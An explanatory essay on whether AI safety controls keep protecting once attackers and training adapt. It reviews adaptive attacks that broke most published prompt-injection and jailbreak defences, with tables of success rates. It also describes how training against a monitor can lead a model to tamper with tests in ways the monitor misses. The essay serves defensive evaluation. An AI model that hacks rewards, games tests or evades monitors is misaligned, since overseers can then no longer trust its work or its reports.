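# Whether safety measures still protect once attackers and trained models adapt to them

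## What it means to respond to a control

MetaSecAlign is a language model trained to ignore instructions that outsiders plant in the emails and files it reads. Its developers reported that 2% of the fixed attacks in a benchmark called AgentDojo succeeded against it. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used an automated search to look for new attacks on the same model, the success rate rose to 96% (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025).

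A control is any measure meant to reduce a harm, such as a filter on what users may ask or a penalty during a model's training. Developers usually test a control against behaviour that developed before the control existed. Once it is in place, people who want the harmful result look for another way to get it. Training can also lead an AI model to a way around the control without anyone looking for one. The protection may then shrink, vanish or hold. In a retest of twelve defences, MetaSecAlign lost nearly all its protection, and most of the twelve did about as badly.

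### Two kinds of search

An optimiser is anything that searches among options for the one that scores best by its own measure. A route planner is one, and so is a burglar who walks down a street trying doors.

When someone attacks a language model, their options are inputs, and the measure is whether the model does what they want. A control aimed at an attacker is called a defence, and a defence built into or around an AI model is called a safeguard. Attacks on language models take two main forms. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse, so the user is working against the model's designer. A universal jailbreak works on most requests of a given kind, so the attacker does not have to start afresh each time. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, to divert it from its user's task. The victim is usually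 the user, who may lose private data or find that the model has deleted files or sent emails for the attacker.

A training process is also an optimiser, but it selects among versions of the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This changes the model's policy, which is roughly how likely it is to do each possible thing in each situation. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards whatever earns reward. Reward hacking is when the model scores well without doing the intended task.

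Developers who worry about reward hacking often add a monitor, which is a model or detector that scores another model's output or internal state for unwanted behaviour. They can run the monitor on a finished model and block whatever it flags. They can also subtract its score from the reward during training, which pushes the monitored model to lower that score.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming exercise, and every attempt that passes the tests earns a reward. Twenty attempts solve the exercise, sixty fail, and twenty pass because the model tampered with the tests. The developers then add a monitor that catches fifteen of the twenty tampered attempts and cancels their reward. The next training update makes those fifteen less likely. It makes the twenty real solutions and the five tampered attempts that the monitor missed more likely, because all twenty-five earned the same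 reward. Whether the model learns to solve exercises or to tamper in ways the monitor misses depends on details such as which of the two is easier to do more often.

None of this requires the model to know that a monitor exists or to want to get past it. A model might acquire such knowledge, and that would make things worse, but the training updates alone are enough to produce the effect. The same applies to one of the attackers that Nasr and colleagues built, a language model that proposed attack texts and received a score for each. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then updated its weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. The intent to defeat the defence came from the researchers, who chose the reward. Such a search can also find texts that score well without defeating the defence, which would be reward hacking by the attack program, so the team checked the successful attacks by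 hand.

### What a test measures

Researchers usually measure attackers by their attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. This rate can depend heavily on whether a case is a single attempt or a whole task. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who can try 300 times on each task will succeed on about 95% of tasks (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Researchers could therefore correctly report either 1% per attempt or 95% per task for the same attack.

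That attacker learns nothing from one try to the next. Adaptation is a new search by the optimiser once a control is in place. During this search, the attacker normally sees which tries came close and works from those.

A static test uses attacks or behaviour fixed before the control was known. Developers of language-model defences commonly re-use published collections of attack prompts that worked on an earlier model. A static test of a monitor runs it on transcripts from a model trained without it. An adaptive test lets the optimiser search again with the control in place. For a monitor, this means training the model with the monitor's score in the reward, then measuring the unwanted behaviour some other way, because the model has been trained to lower the monitor's score.

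Some tests fall between the two. Researchers sometimes run a stock attack algorithm against their defence with modest computing power and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues do not count this as adaptive, and reserve the word for attackers who tailor their method to the defence and use substantial resources. Under the broader definition above, it is an adaptive test with a very small search budget, meaning the tries, time, money or computation available to an optimiser. The size of that budget matters more than which word is used.

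The results of both tests can be used to divide a control's protection into a transient gain, which adaptation removes, and a durable gain, which remains. Suppose attackers succeed on 80 of 100 tasks against an unprotected model. Once a control is in place, their old attacks succeed on 5, but after a week of looking for new attacks they succeed on 60. The static test shows 75 percentage points of protection, of which 55 are transient and 20 are durable. (A careful tester would also give the attackers a week against the unprotected model, since the extra time might have raised the 80 as well.) For MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose by 94 points between the two tests, from 2% to 96%. Because no success rate exceeds 100%, the durable gain against that particular search cannot be more than 4 points, whatever the rate for an unprotected model.

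"Durable" is an incomplete word until somebody states the budget and the access. The 20 points in the example survived one week of work by one group of attackers. A month might remove them, and so might a look inside the model. On access, Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's weights and can observe and compute anything inside it.
- Black-box with scores: the attacker can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities or similar scores that the model assigns to its possible outputs.
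- Black-box with output only: the attacker sees the final text or label and nothing else.

An attacker at any of these levels may or may not know how the defence works. For a training process, the corresponding questions are how many rounds of updates it runs and whether the monitor's score affects the reward.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, regardless of how much computing that takes. They would not call a defence secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in 24 hours. That is a reasonable standard for security research. But a defence that takes a day to break on a cluster still gives lasting protection against somebody with a laptop and an hour, which may describe many misusers. A claim that a safeguard "holds" or "fails" is therefore not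 very informative unless it is accompanied by a description of the attacker's resources.

A test can also miss the attacker's response altogether. An attacker may respond to a control by moving to another target, method or time, which is called displacement. If the tester watches only the original target, displacement looks the same as the control succeeding.

### Kerckhoffs, Goodhart and Lucas

Military cryptographers argued about these questions in the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army cipher. The second, now famous, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. By secrecy he meant that of the tables, code dictionaries and devices. The key, which correspondents can change, stays secret. He reasoned that if many officers carry the secret apparatus,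 any engagement that one of them takes part in may compromise it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, that security must lie in the choice of keys alone, and quotes Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system".

Kerckhoffs also argued that a transient gain was not enough. Some people held that a cipher only needs to resist attack for three or four hours, because wartime orders matter for no longer than that and the key can always be changed. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay valuable for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And an enemy who has worked out the key from one message can immediately read every later message in that key, so only the first message is protected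 for those hours. He considered it essential that a cipher's key can be changed at will, but thought it unwise to count on changing it during a long campaign.

He illustrated this with a story from the time of the Russo-Turkish war. A coded dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try to decipher it without the key. The son succeeded within a few hours, so the ministry had accidentally carried out an adaptive test of its own cipher.

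The first of Kerckhoffs's six requirements, which gets less attention, is that the cipher be materially, if not mathematically, indecipherable. Kerckhoffs accepted that no system could meet his second requirement and be mathematically unbreakable, but he maintained that breaking it could still be beyond an enemy's practical means. His standard for security therefore already depended on the attacker's resources.

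Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the quantity of money in the economy as a target for controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of that quantity that had tracked national income most steadily. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and the British economist Charles Goodhart discussed the results in a 1975 paper for a conference in Sydney, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the steady relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart commented that any regular pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording, that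 a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned post on a central-banking blog written in Goodhart's own voice, describes the law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He acknowledges that the oil shock and a property boom and bust in the same years would have weakened the relationships to some extent anyway. Another reason for caution also applies to AI controls. Anyone who picks the steadiest of several data series is picking partly on luck, which tends not to repeat. Similarly, a defence that a developer chose because it scored best on one benchmark will probably do somewhat worse on the next, even if no attacker has responded to it, so a fall in measured protection is not always due to adaptation.

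The American economist Robert Lucas analysed this problem in 1976. Economists were fitting large models to past data and using them to simulate untried policies. Lucas granted that the models were well designed for short-term forecasts. He argued that they were useless for predicting the effects of a change of policy, because their equations summarise how people make decisions, and those decisions depend partly on the policy in force, so the equations change when the policy does. The standard example is the historical link between high inflation and low unemployment. If a government tried to raise employment through permanently higher inflation, firms would come to expect the inflation and adjust their hiring.

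Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the American gold depository, so its record shows no connection between spending on guards and the number of robberies. Dismissing the guards on that basis would ignore how robbers would respond. Lucas's remedy was to model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, abilities and resources, and to use them to work out how people would behave.

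*Goodhart's law* presents the law as containing the core of Lucas's critique, since a new control gives the people under it a new incentive. It also argues that the law applies somewhat more widely than the critique, because the authorities respond too. Once they have announced a target, they would like to be seen to meet it, and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so. A company that has announced a safeguard is in much the same position.

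Still, the three claims differ in kind. Kerckhoffs gives designers a rule and does not predict that controls will fail. He thought a system could survive the enemy's full knowledge of it, and Nasr and colleagues note that many real-world mechanisms stay secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. Goodhart reports a tendency towards failure but does not explain it. Lucas argues that behaviour changes with policy, and that the old data cannot show how much or in which direction. For safety controls the change is usually for the worse, but we know this because attackers want to defeat the controls, not from Lucas's argument alone.

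The ideas of Kerckhoffs, Lucas and Goodhart don't fit attackers and training processes equally well. An attacker resembles both Kerckhoffs's enemy, who captures the codebook, and Lucas's firms, which form expectations and plan around them. A training process does neither, but its reward changes whenever the monitor's score changes, and over enough updates this can have much the same effect on the policy as knowing where the monitor is weak. Goodhart's remark, though loose, fits training best because it assumes only pressure and doesn't specify who or what responds.

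## How a control changes what is worth searching for

A little notation makes the split between transient and durable gains exact. It also shows when a static test must overstate a control's benefit and when it can understate it.

An optimiser picks an option x and receives a payoff U(x, c), where c is the control and c = 0 means that there is no control. The same choice does harm H(x, c). Write x₀ for the option with the highest payoff before the control, and x₁ for the one with the highest payoff once the control is in place. Then:

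- static effect = H(x₀, 0) − H(x₀, c)
- adapted effect = H(x₀, 0) − H(x₁, c)

The static effect is the effect of changing the control while behaviour stays the same. The adapted effect also includes the change in behaviour. If x₁ is the best option the optimiser can find with a stated budget and access, the adapted effect is the durable gain. The transient gain is the difference between the two effects, H(x₁, c) − H(x₀, c).

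Suppose first that payoff equals harm, as for a vandal who cares only about damage. Under the control, x₁ does at least as much harm as any other option, including x₀. So H(x₁, c) ≥ H(x₀, c), and the static effect is at least as large as the adapted effect. They are equal only if no option does more harm than x₀ under the control. The same proof works for any payoff that ranks the options in the same order as harm.

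If the control makes no option more harmful than it was, the vandal's adaptation can wipe out the gain but can't leave the defender worse off than before. Then H(x₁, c) ≤ H(x₁, 0) ≤ H(x₀, 0), so the adapted effect cannot be negative.

Tests of language-model defences come close to this case, because the search program's score is usually some version of attack success, which is also the harm the tester records. Real searches do not find the true maximum, but the inequality still holds as long as the search retries the old attacks and keeps them if it finds nothing better. If the success rate is lower in an adaptive test than in the static test, the adaptive search was therefore probably weak.

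Most attackers also care about what an attack costs them. Let V be the value of the prize, p(x, c) the probability that attack x succeeds, and k(x) its cost, so that the payoff is V·p(x, c) − k(x), and let harm be the probability of success. Because x₁ is the best choice under the control, its payoff is at least that of x₀, which rearranges to

p(x₁, c) − p(x₀, c) ≥ [k(x₁) − k(x₀)] / V.

If the new attack takes at least as many resources as the old one, the right-hand side is zero or positive, and the static test again overstates the protection or measures it correctly. The test can understate the protection only if the attacker switches to something that takes fewer resources. Giving up counts as such a switch, because it takes none.

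### When the reward is not the harm

For a model in training, the payoff is the reward, and reward hacking is a problem because a harmful behaviour can earn more reward than a harmless one. For example, a model might train on programming exercises where crude tampering with the tests earns an average reward of 1.0, while honest work earns 0.9 because some exercises are too hard. Tampering has a harm of 1 and honest work a harm of 0. If we assume for simplicity that the model's policy settles on a single behaviour, training leads to crude tampering.

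The developers add a monitor that takes 0.3 off the reward for crude tampering. If they measure the old policy again, they find as much tampering as before, because a penalty in the training reward does not change a finished model's behaviour. The static effect is therefore 0. If they retrain, honest work earns 0.9 and crude tampering earns 0.7, so the harm falls to 0 and the adapted effect is 1, a benefit that the static test misses entirely.

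Suppose there is another possible behaviour, a subtler kind of tampering that earns 0.95 and that the monitor does not catch. Retraining then produces the subtle tampering, and the adapted effect drops to 0. If the subtle tampering does twice the damage of the crude kind, the adapted effect is −1. The static effect is 0 in all these cases, so it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the adapted effect. The adapted effect depends on which behaviour comes next in the reward ranking, and a test of the old policy contains no information about that.

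### Two routes and a prize

An attacker can reach a prize worth 10 by either of two routes. Route A succeeds with probability 0.9 and costs 1, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Route B succeeds with probability 0.7 and costs 2, so its expected payoff is only 5, and the attacker takes route A.

A defence then cuts the success rate on route A from 0.9 to 0.05. A static test, which replays the old attack, measures this as 85 percentage points of protection. But route A's payoff is now 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, while route B's is still 5. The attacker moves to route B and succeeds with probability 0.7, so the lasting gain from the defence is 20 percentage points.

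The defence works better against attackers who have less to win. Before the defence, route A was worth taking for any prize above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Afterwards, the route that becomes profitable at the smallest prize is route B, which needs a prize above 2/0.7, or about 2.86. Attackers whose prize lies between those two values now stay away, so their success rate falls from 0.9 to 0. This is a slightly larger drop than in the static test, and it lasts as long as the costs and success rates stay the same.

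The durable gain depends on who is attacking. Suppose that 60 attackers have a prize of 10 and another 40 have a prize of 2. Without the defence, 90 of the 100 succeed on average. With it, only 5 would succeed if they all kept to route A. Instead, the 40 with the smaller prize give up and the other 60 move to route B, where 42 succeed. Of the 48 successful attacks that the defence prevents for good, 36 would have come from the attackers who give up and 12 from those who move, because route B is less reliable. How often real attackers move or give up varies by crime and has to be measured. The calculation also assumes that each attacker makes only one attempt. An attacker who needs little effort or money to try again could keep trying route A.

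A control can even increase harm. Suppose two routes give attackers the same prize of 10. The first costs 1 and does harm of 5, while the second costs 5 and does harm of 8. Attackers prefer the first route because it costs less. If a defender blocks it completely, the static effect is 5. But the second route still gives attackers a net gain of 10 − 5 = 5, so they switch to it, and harm rises from 5 to 8.

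The block can still help, because attackers with a prize between 1 and 5 will give up. If q is the share of attackers with a prize above 5, and everyone else has a prize between 1 and 5, the block changes the average harm from 5 to 8q, so it reduces harm if q is below five eighths. A defender who knows both routes in detail but doesn't know how much attackers stand to gain can't tell whether blocking the easier one will help.

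### Four ways to act on a search

The defence in the route example almost removed an option. Controls can also raise the cost of options, withhold the feedback that a search relies on, or change which option ranks first. The table shows these effects on the two routes, for attackers seeking a large prize and attackers seeking a small one.

| Control | Attacker with a prize of 10 | Attacker with a prize of 2 |
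|---|---|---|
| None | Takes route A, succeeds with probability 0.9 | Takes route A, succeeds with probability 0.9 |
| Success on route A cut to 0.05 | Takes route B, succeeds with probability 0.7 | Stays away |
| Extra cost of 1 on every attack | Takes route A, succeeds with probability 0.9 | Stays away |
| Success on route A cut to 0.05 in secret | Tries route A; after one failure, takes route B | Tries route A; after one failure, stays away |
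| Success on route A cut to 0.05, and a payment of 6 for reporting the flaw behind route B | Reports the flaw | Reports the flaw |

Removing an option reduces the attacker's payoff only by the gap between the best option and the next best, which is 3 in this example (8 − 5). Removing an option that nobody uses doesn't reduce it at all. If the defender had blocked only route B, every attacker would have kept using route A, and a test would have shown no benefit. Once route A is blocked, blocking route B as well stops the attacker with the prize of 10. Someone who tested the two defences separately would conclude that the one on route A is nearly perfect and the one on route B is worthless, even though most of the protection comes from having both.

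A cost that falls equally on every attack, such as a fee to open an account, leaves the ranking of the routes unchanged, so attackers do not switch between them. The fee of 1 raises the smallest worthwhile prize from about 1.11 to about 2.22 and does not affect the success of attackers with larger prizes. If the cost falls on route A alone, the attacker with a prize of 10 stays on that route for an extra charge of up to 3 and moves to route B if the charge is higher.

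Withholding feedback changes only what the attacker knows about the payoffs. In the secret version of the defence, suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the defender has blocked route A. The attacker then expects route A to succeed about 82% of the time and still prefers it to route B. Failures are common on a blocked route and rare on an open one, so by Bayes' rule a single failure raises the attacker's estimate of the chance of a block from 10% to 51%. The expected success rate of route A falls to 46%, and route B becomes more attractive. Secrecy has therefore delayed the attacker's switch to route B by one attempt. The delay would be longer if attackers could not tell a failure from a success, or if each failure were weaker evidence of a block.

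Paying for reports of flaws changes the attacker's ranking by making a harmless option more attractive. An offer of 6 would not by itself tempt the attacker with a prize of 10, who could make 8 on route A, but it becomes the better option once the defence has reduced the best attack to 5. The defender also pays the attacker with a prize of 2, who would have given up anyway, so the offer is not cheap. Controls on a training process usually work by changing the ranking. A penalty in the reward doesn't make any behaviour impossible, so it works only if a better behaviour then ranks highest.

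### Why responses tend to grow

Attackers cannot change everything at once. In the week after a defence appears, they may have the same tools, skills and targets, and adjust only how they spend their time. Under the Le Chatelier principle, which Paul Samuelson brought into economics in 1947, the response to a change grows as more things become adjustable. *The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) states his version as follows: a firm's or household's demand for a good responds more strongly to its price in the long run than in the short run, for small price changes around a long-run equilibrium. The paper extends this result to large changes and to a wide range of other optimisation problems. The principle is named after a chemist, although *Lecture 6*, a set of University of Wisconsin economics course notes, remarks that the chemical principle seems to be more or less the opposite.

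The notes prove that when wages rise, a firm that uses workers and machines cuts its workforce further once it can also change its number of machines. At first that number is fixed, so the firm can only cut workers. If workers and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive, the firm then reduces its machines, which makes the remaining workers worth less to it, so it cuts more of them. If they are substitutes, the firm buys more machines, which also makes workers worth less, so it again cuts more of them.

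The same logic applies to an attacker. Let x be the hours an attacker spends on a new line of attack, y the amount of software they have built for it, and θx + xy − x² − y² their payoff, where θ is the basic return to an hour's work. The term xy makes hours and software complements. With θ = 3, the best choice is x = 2 and y = 1. A defence then closes the old line of attack, and θ for the new one rises to 6. While y is still 1, the attacker raises x to 3.5. Once they have time to write more software, the best choice becomes x = 4 and y = 2. A test soon after the defence appeared would have measured only three quarters of the eventual increase in hours.

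The principle has conditions. *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2025) gives the most general version so far. It allows every adjustment to have a cost, instead of assuming that some choices are frozen at first and others free. It makes two main assumptions. First, the optimiser's choices must be complements, meaning that doing more of one never makes it less attractive to do more of another, and the change in circumstances must make higher choices more attractive. Second, the cost of adjusting must be monotone, meaning that a smaller adjustment never costs more than a larger one in the same direction. Under these assumptions, the short-run response lies between the starting point and the long-run response (setting aside ties between equally good choices).

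The theorem still applies to two substitutes, because one can treat "less of y" as the second choice, which makes the pair complements. This does not work with three options that are all substitutes for one another. *Lecture 6* gives the example of a firm that uses workers, machines and electricity. Higher wages make the firm want more machines and more electricity, but using more electricity makes it want fewer machines, so it could end up with more machines or fewer. An attacker with three or more routes that substitute for one another is in much the same position, so the theorem does not guarantee that a move towards any one of them will keep growing.

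*Lecture 6* also has a case in which the response shrinks over time. A firm can shut down, or it can make goods worth 10 with either two workers or one worker and one machine. A worker costs 2 and a machine 3, so the firm starts with two workers. The price of a worker then rises to 6. Two workers would now cost 12, and the firm has no machine yet, so it shuts down. Later it can buy a machine, and it reopens because one worker and a machine cost 9. It has gone from two workers to none, then back to one. Similarly, someone who studied attackers just after a new defence might find them all gone, but some might return once they had retooled.

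The condition on costs can fail too. Dekel, Quah and Sinander's preprint of the same paper (2022) gives an example in which the best long-run move is a step of 2, but only a step of 3 or more is possible in the short run, so the optimiser takes a step of 3 and later comes back to 2. An attacker who can rent a network of hijacked computers only as a whole could overshoot in this way.

Even where the principle holds, it describes only the size of a response, not its harm. Attackers who respond to a defence by building up a new line of attack keep building it up, but if they respond by withdrawing, they keep withdrawing and the protection improves with time.

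These conditions are unnecessary for the vandal, whose payoff is the harm itself. He can do in the long run anything he can do in the short run, so his best long-run option does at least as much harm as his best short-run one. If he can always return to his original attack, the static effect is at least as large as the short-run adapted effect, which is at least as large as the long-run one.

None of this shows how soon attackers will respond. Dekel and colleagues point out that the direction of a response depends on whether costs are monotone, while its speed depends on their curvature, or how quickly the cost of each further adjustment rises. If switching to a new method has a large fixed cost, attackers may keep their current method for a long time and then switch all at once. A month with few attacks after a new defence is therefore consistent with either a lasting gain or a delay.

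They also compare an agent who plans ahead with a succession of short-lived agents, each of whom inherits the last one's position and cares only about the present. Under similar assumptions, the short-lived agents move in the same direction as the planner, though possibly more slowly. This is encouraging for applying such results to loosely connected attackers who inherit one another's tools, or to a training process, which does not plan ahead. The fit to training is rough, because a training update makes a small improvement rather than finding the best available choice.

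### Choosing a control with the response in mind

A defender who expects attackers to adapt can choose the control that works best after they do. In the route example, the defence cut route A's success rate by 0.85. The defender could instead spread the same total reduction over both routes, cutting route A from 0.9 to 0.35 and route B from 0.7 to 0.4. For the attacker with a prize of 10, route A is then worth 2.5 and route B is worth 2, so the attacker stays on route A and succeeds with probability 0.35, half the 0.7 that the concentrated defence allowed. Static tests can rank two such defences in the wrong order. Here, a static test would rank the concentrated defence higher because it cuts the old attack's success rate to 0.05, but the test would miss that the attacker then switches to route B.

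Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it and responds. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to machine learning. Its opening example is a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor until parents learn that the school uses it and fill an attic with unread books.

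In their game, one player, Jury, publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each case. The other player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change a case's features, at a cost both players know. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change. A change is therefore worth making only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury's score is how often the rule, applied to the changed features, gives the right answer for the original ones.

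*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example of a test that candidates with a true score of 50 or more deserve to pass. If nobody games the test, a pass mark of 50 makes no mistakes. Now suppose scores are whole numbers and candidates find it worthwhile to gain up to two extra points by gaming the test. Candidates on 48 and 49 then pass too. Raising the pass mark to 52 makes the rule perfectly accurate again, because candidates on 50 and 51 can still pass by gaming the test, but those on 49 or below cannot. However, the candidates on 50 and 51 now have to game the test to get a pass they deserve. A stricter filter on a language model can have a similar effect if legitimate users have to reword harmless requests.

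Hardt and colleagues showed that a simple cut-off is all Jury needs when costs are what they call separable. In the simplest version, each set of features has a cost, and moving to a higher-cost set costs the difference. Whatever rule Jury publishes, everyone who can reach the lowest-cost acceptable set for less than 2 will be accepted. Two rules with the same lowest-cost acceptable set therefore accept exactly the same people, so a complicated rule gains nothing over a cut-off on cost. Jury can find a nearly optimal cut-off from a modest number of labelled examples.

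The researchers tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They scored 15 features by how much a spammer would lose by changing them. Removing a web address or phone number scores high because the advert may no longer serve its purpose, whereas adding words scores low. They then used these scores to calculate how a spammer would respond to each classifier. Their method beat a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, even when the simulated spammers did only a little gaming and when the assumed scores were noticeably wrong. But no actual spammer took part, and the researchers made up the scores, which they call "rather arbitrary". The experiment supports the claim that a rough idea of what spammers would lose is enough if attackers behave as the model assumes, but it didn't test whether they do.

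With less convenient costs, the problem becomes computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, even if Jury knows the right answer for every case, no fast algorithm can reliably get very close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change improves, is hard to find. These are worst-case results, so particular problems may be easy, but a defender cannot always follow the advice to anticipate the response.

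Hardt and colleagues think that keeping the rule secret "is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot from which cases pass, though they allow that some problems may require secrecy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that secrecy can also harm the defender directly. It defines the price of opacity as the extra prediction error that a strategy-robust classifier makes when it is hidden, and gives a condition under which this price is positive. In the pass-mark example, suppose the mark is secretly 52 and everyone believes it is 50. The rule relies on deserving candidates adjusting to the real mark, but those on 50 and 51 see no need to do anything, so they fail. This argument has less force for attackers on a language model, because the defender does not want to help them adjust, but it does apply to the legitimate users whom the same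 filter screens.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, describes work showing that a classifier trained only to minimize errors on past data performs poorly once people respond to it. The remedy in all these models depends on the response taking effort. If candidates could add as many points as they liked without effort, no pass mark would separate the deserving from the rest. Similarly, if an attacker can easily reword a forbidden request and still get help, a filter that judges the wording can do little to stop them, even if its designer anticipates every response. The filter can do more if it judges something the attacker must keep in order to succeed, like the spammer's web address.

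## Attackers who redesign the attack around a published defence

Researchers were retesting published defences for image classifiers well before they turned to language models. These defences were meant to counter adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past all ten of the detection methods they tested. With Anish Athalye, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they explained why many other defences had looked strong. The standard attacks follow the gradient, a calculation of how each pixel should change to increase the classifier's error. Some defences made the gradient useless without eliminating the misleading images, and attackers found those images again by approximating the gradient another way. Florian Tramèr,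 Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the developers had tried to test them against attacks designed around them. These thirteen weren't a random sample. In comments published with the paper by NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, a reviewer pointed out that it mainly covered defences that do not train the classifier on attacks.

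Nasr and colleagues think that people who build defences for language models have forgotten this, and that testing is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago. One reason is that automated attacks take more computation and are less reliable on text than on images. GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many developers therefore test with old attack texts instead.

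### Twelve defences and one loop

The attacks in Nasr and colleagues' 2026 USENIX Security paper all repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the promising ones, and changes how new candidates are proposed. The team ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers, and chose for each defence the version that seemed most likely to work.

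In the evolutionary search, a language model reads a sample of earlier attempts with their scores and writes eight new ones. The program plants each new attempt in material that the defended assistant will read, and a second language model scores the result from 1 to 10 by how close the attack came to succeeding. Scores that recorded only success or failure would not separate near misses from hopeless attempts, and the search would be little better than guessing. The reinforcement-learning attacker makes five attempts per session, receiving the score and the system's reply after each, and runs 32 sessions for every target. It is also given the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

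The team tested eight of the twelve defences by running the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office jobs such as handling messages and booking travel, and the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. They used 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. In the table, the static attack is a fixed template supplied with the benchmark. The adaptive rate is the share of pairings for which the search found a successful attack within 800 queries.

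| Defence and model | Type of defence | Static attack | Adaptive search | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
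| PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| None, Llama 3.3 70B | – | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign, a retrained Llama 3.3 70B | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting | Training and prompting | 1% | 99% | 68% |

On an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search raised the attack success rate from 30% to 100%. Much of the rise in the rows with a defence therefore comes from replacing one stock text with hundreds of tailored attempts, which would have helped the attacker even without a defence. Compared with the undefended model's 100% under the search, Spotlighting lowered the success rate on Gemini by 1 percentage point and PIGuard lowered it by 29.

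The comparison also makes the rise in attack success against Spotlighting, from 1% to over 95%, somewhat less striking. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%, so it provided very little protection even before attackers adapted. MetaSecAlign's training cut Llama's static rate from 35% to 5% in this test (its developers had reported 2%), and 4 points of that 30-point reduction remained after the search. Attacks on MetaSecAlign also took longer, with a median of 37 queries per successful search, compared with 14 on the original Llama.

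Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Their results for Gemini don't fit that claim well. PIGuard and MELON, the two defences with a 0% success rate for static attacks, also had the lowest success rates for adaptive attacks. The static test was badly wrong about how much protection each defence gave, but it ranked the two best defences first.

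On GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the template failed every time, with or without a defence. The search succeeded on 75% of pairings with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Both defences therefore reduced the success rate considerably, and the Spotlighting result fits poorly with the team's view that prompting defences add nothing. The researchers believe that running several searches in parallel for each task would raise the success rates, but they did not test this. They also found that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so some of the difference between the defended and undefended rates could be due to chance.

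### Why the first results did not carry over

Prompting defences add instructions to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to attend to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both are designed for attacks that distract the model from the user's task. The search found attacks that presented the harmful action as part of that task, so emphasising the task did not help. A third defence, RPO, uses a computer search to find an instruction that blocks known jailbreaks. When RPO was tested against new jailbreaks on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests and the gradient attack on 96%. The text added by these defences blocked particular inputs but left the model vulnerable to the same types of attack that worked without it.

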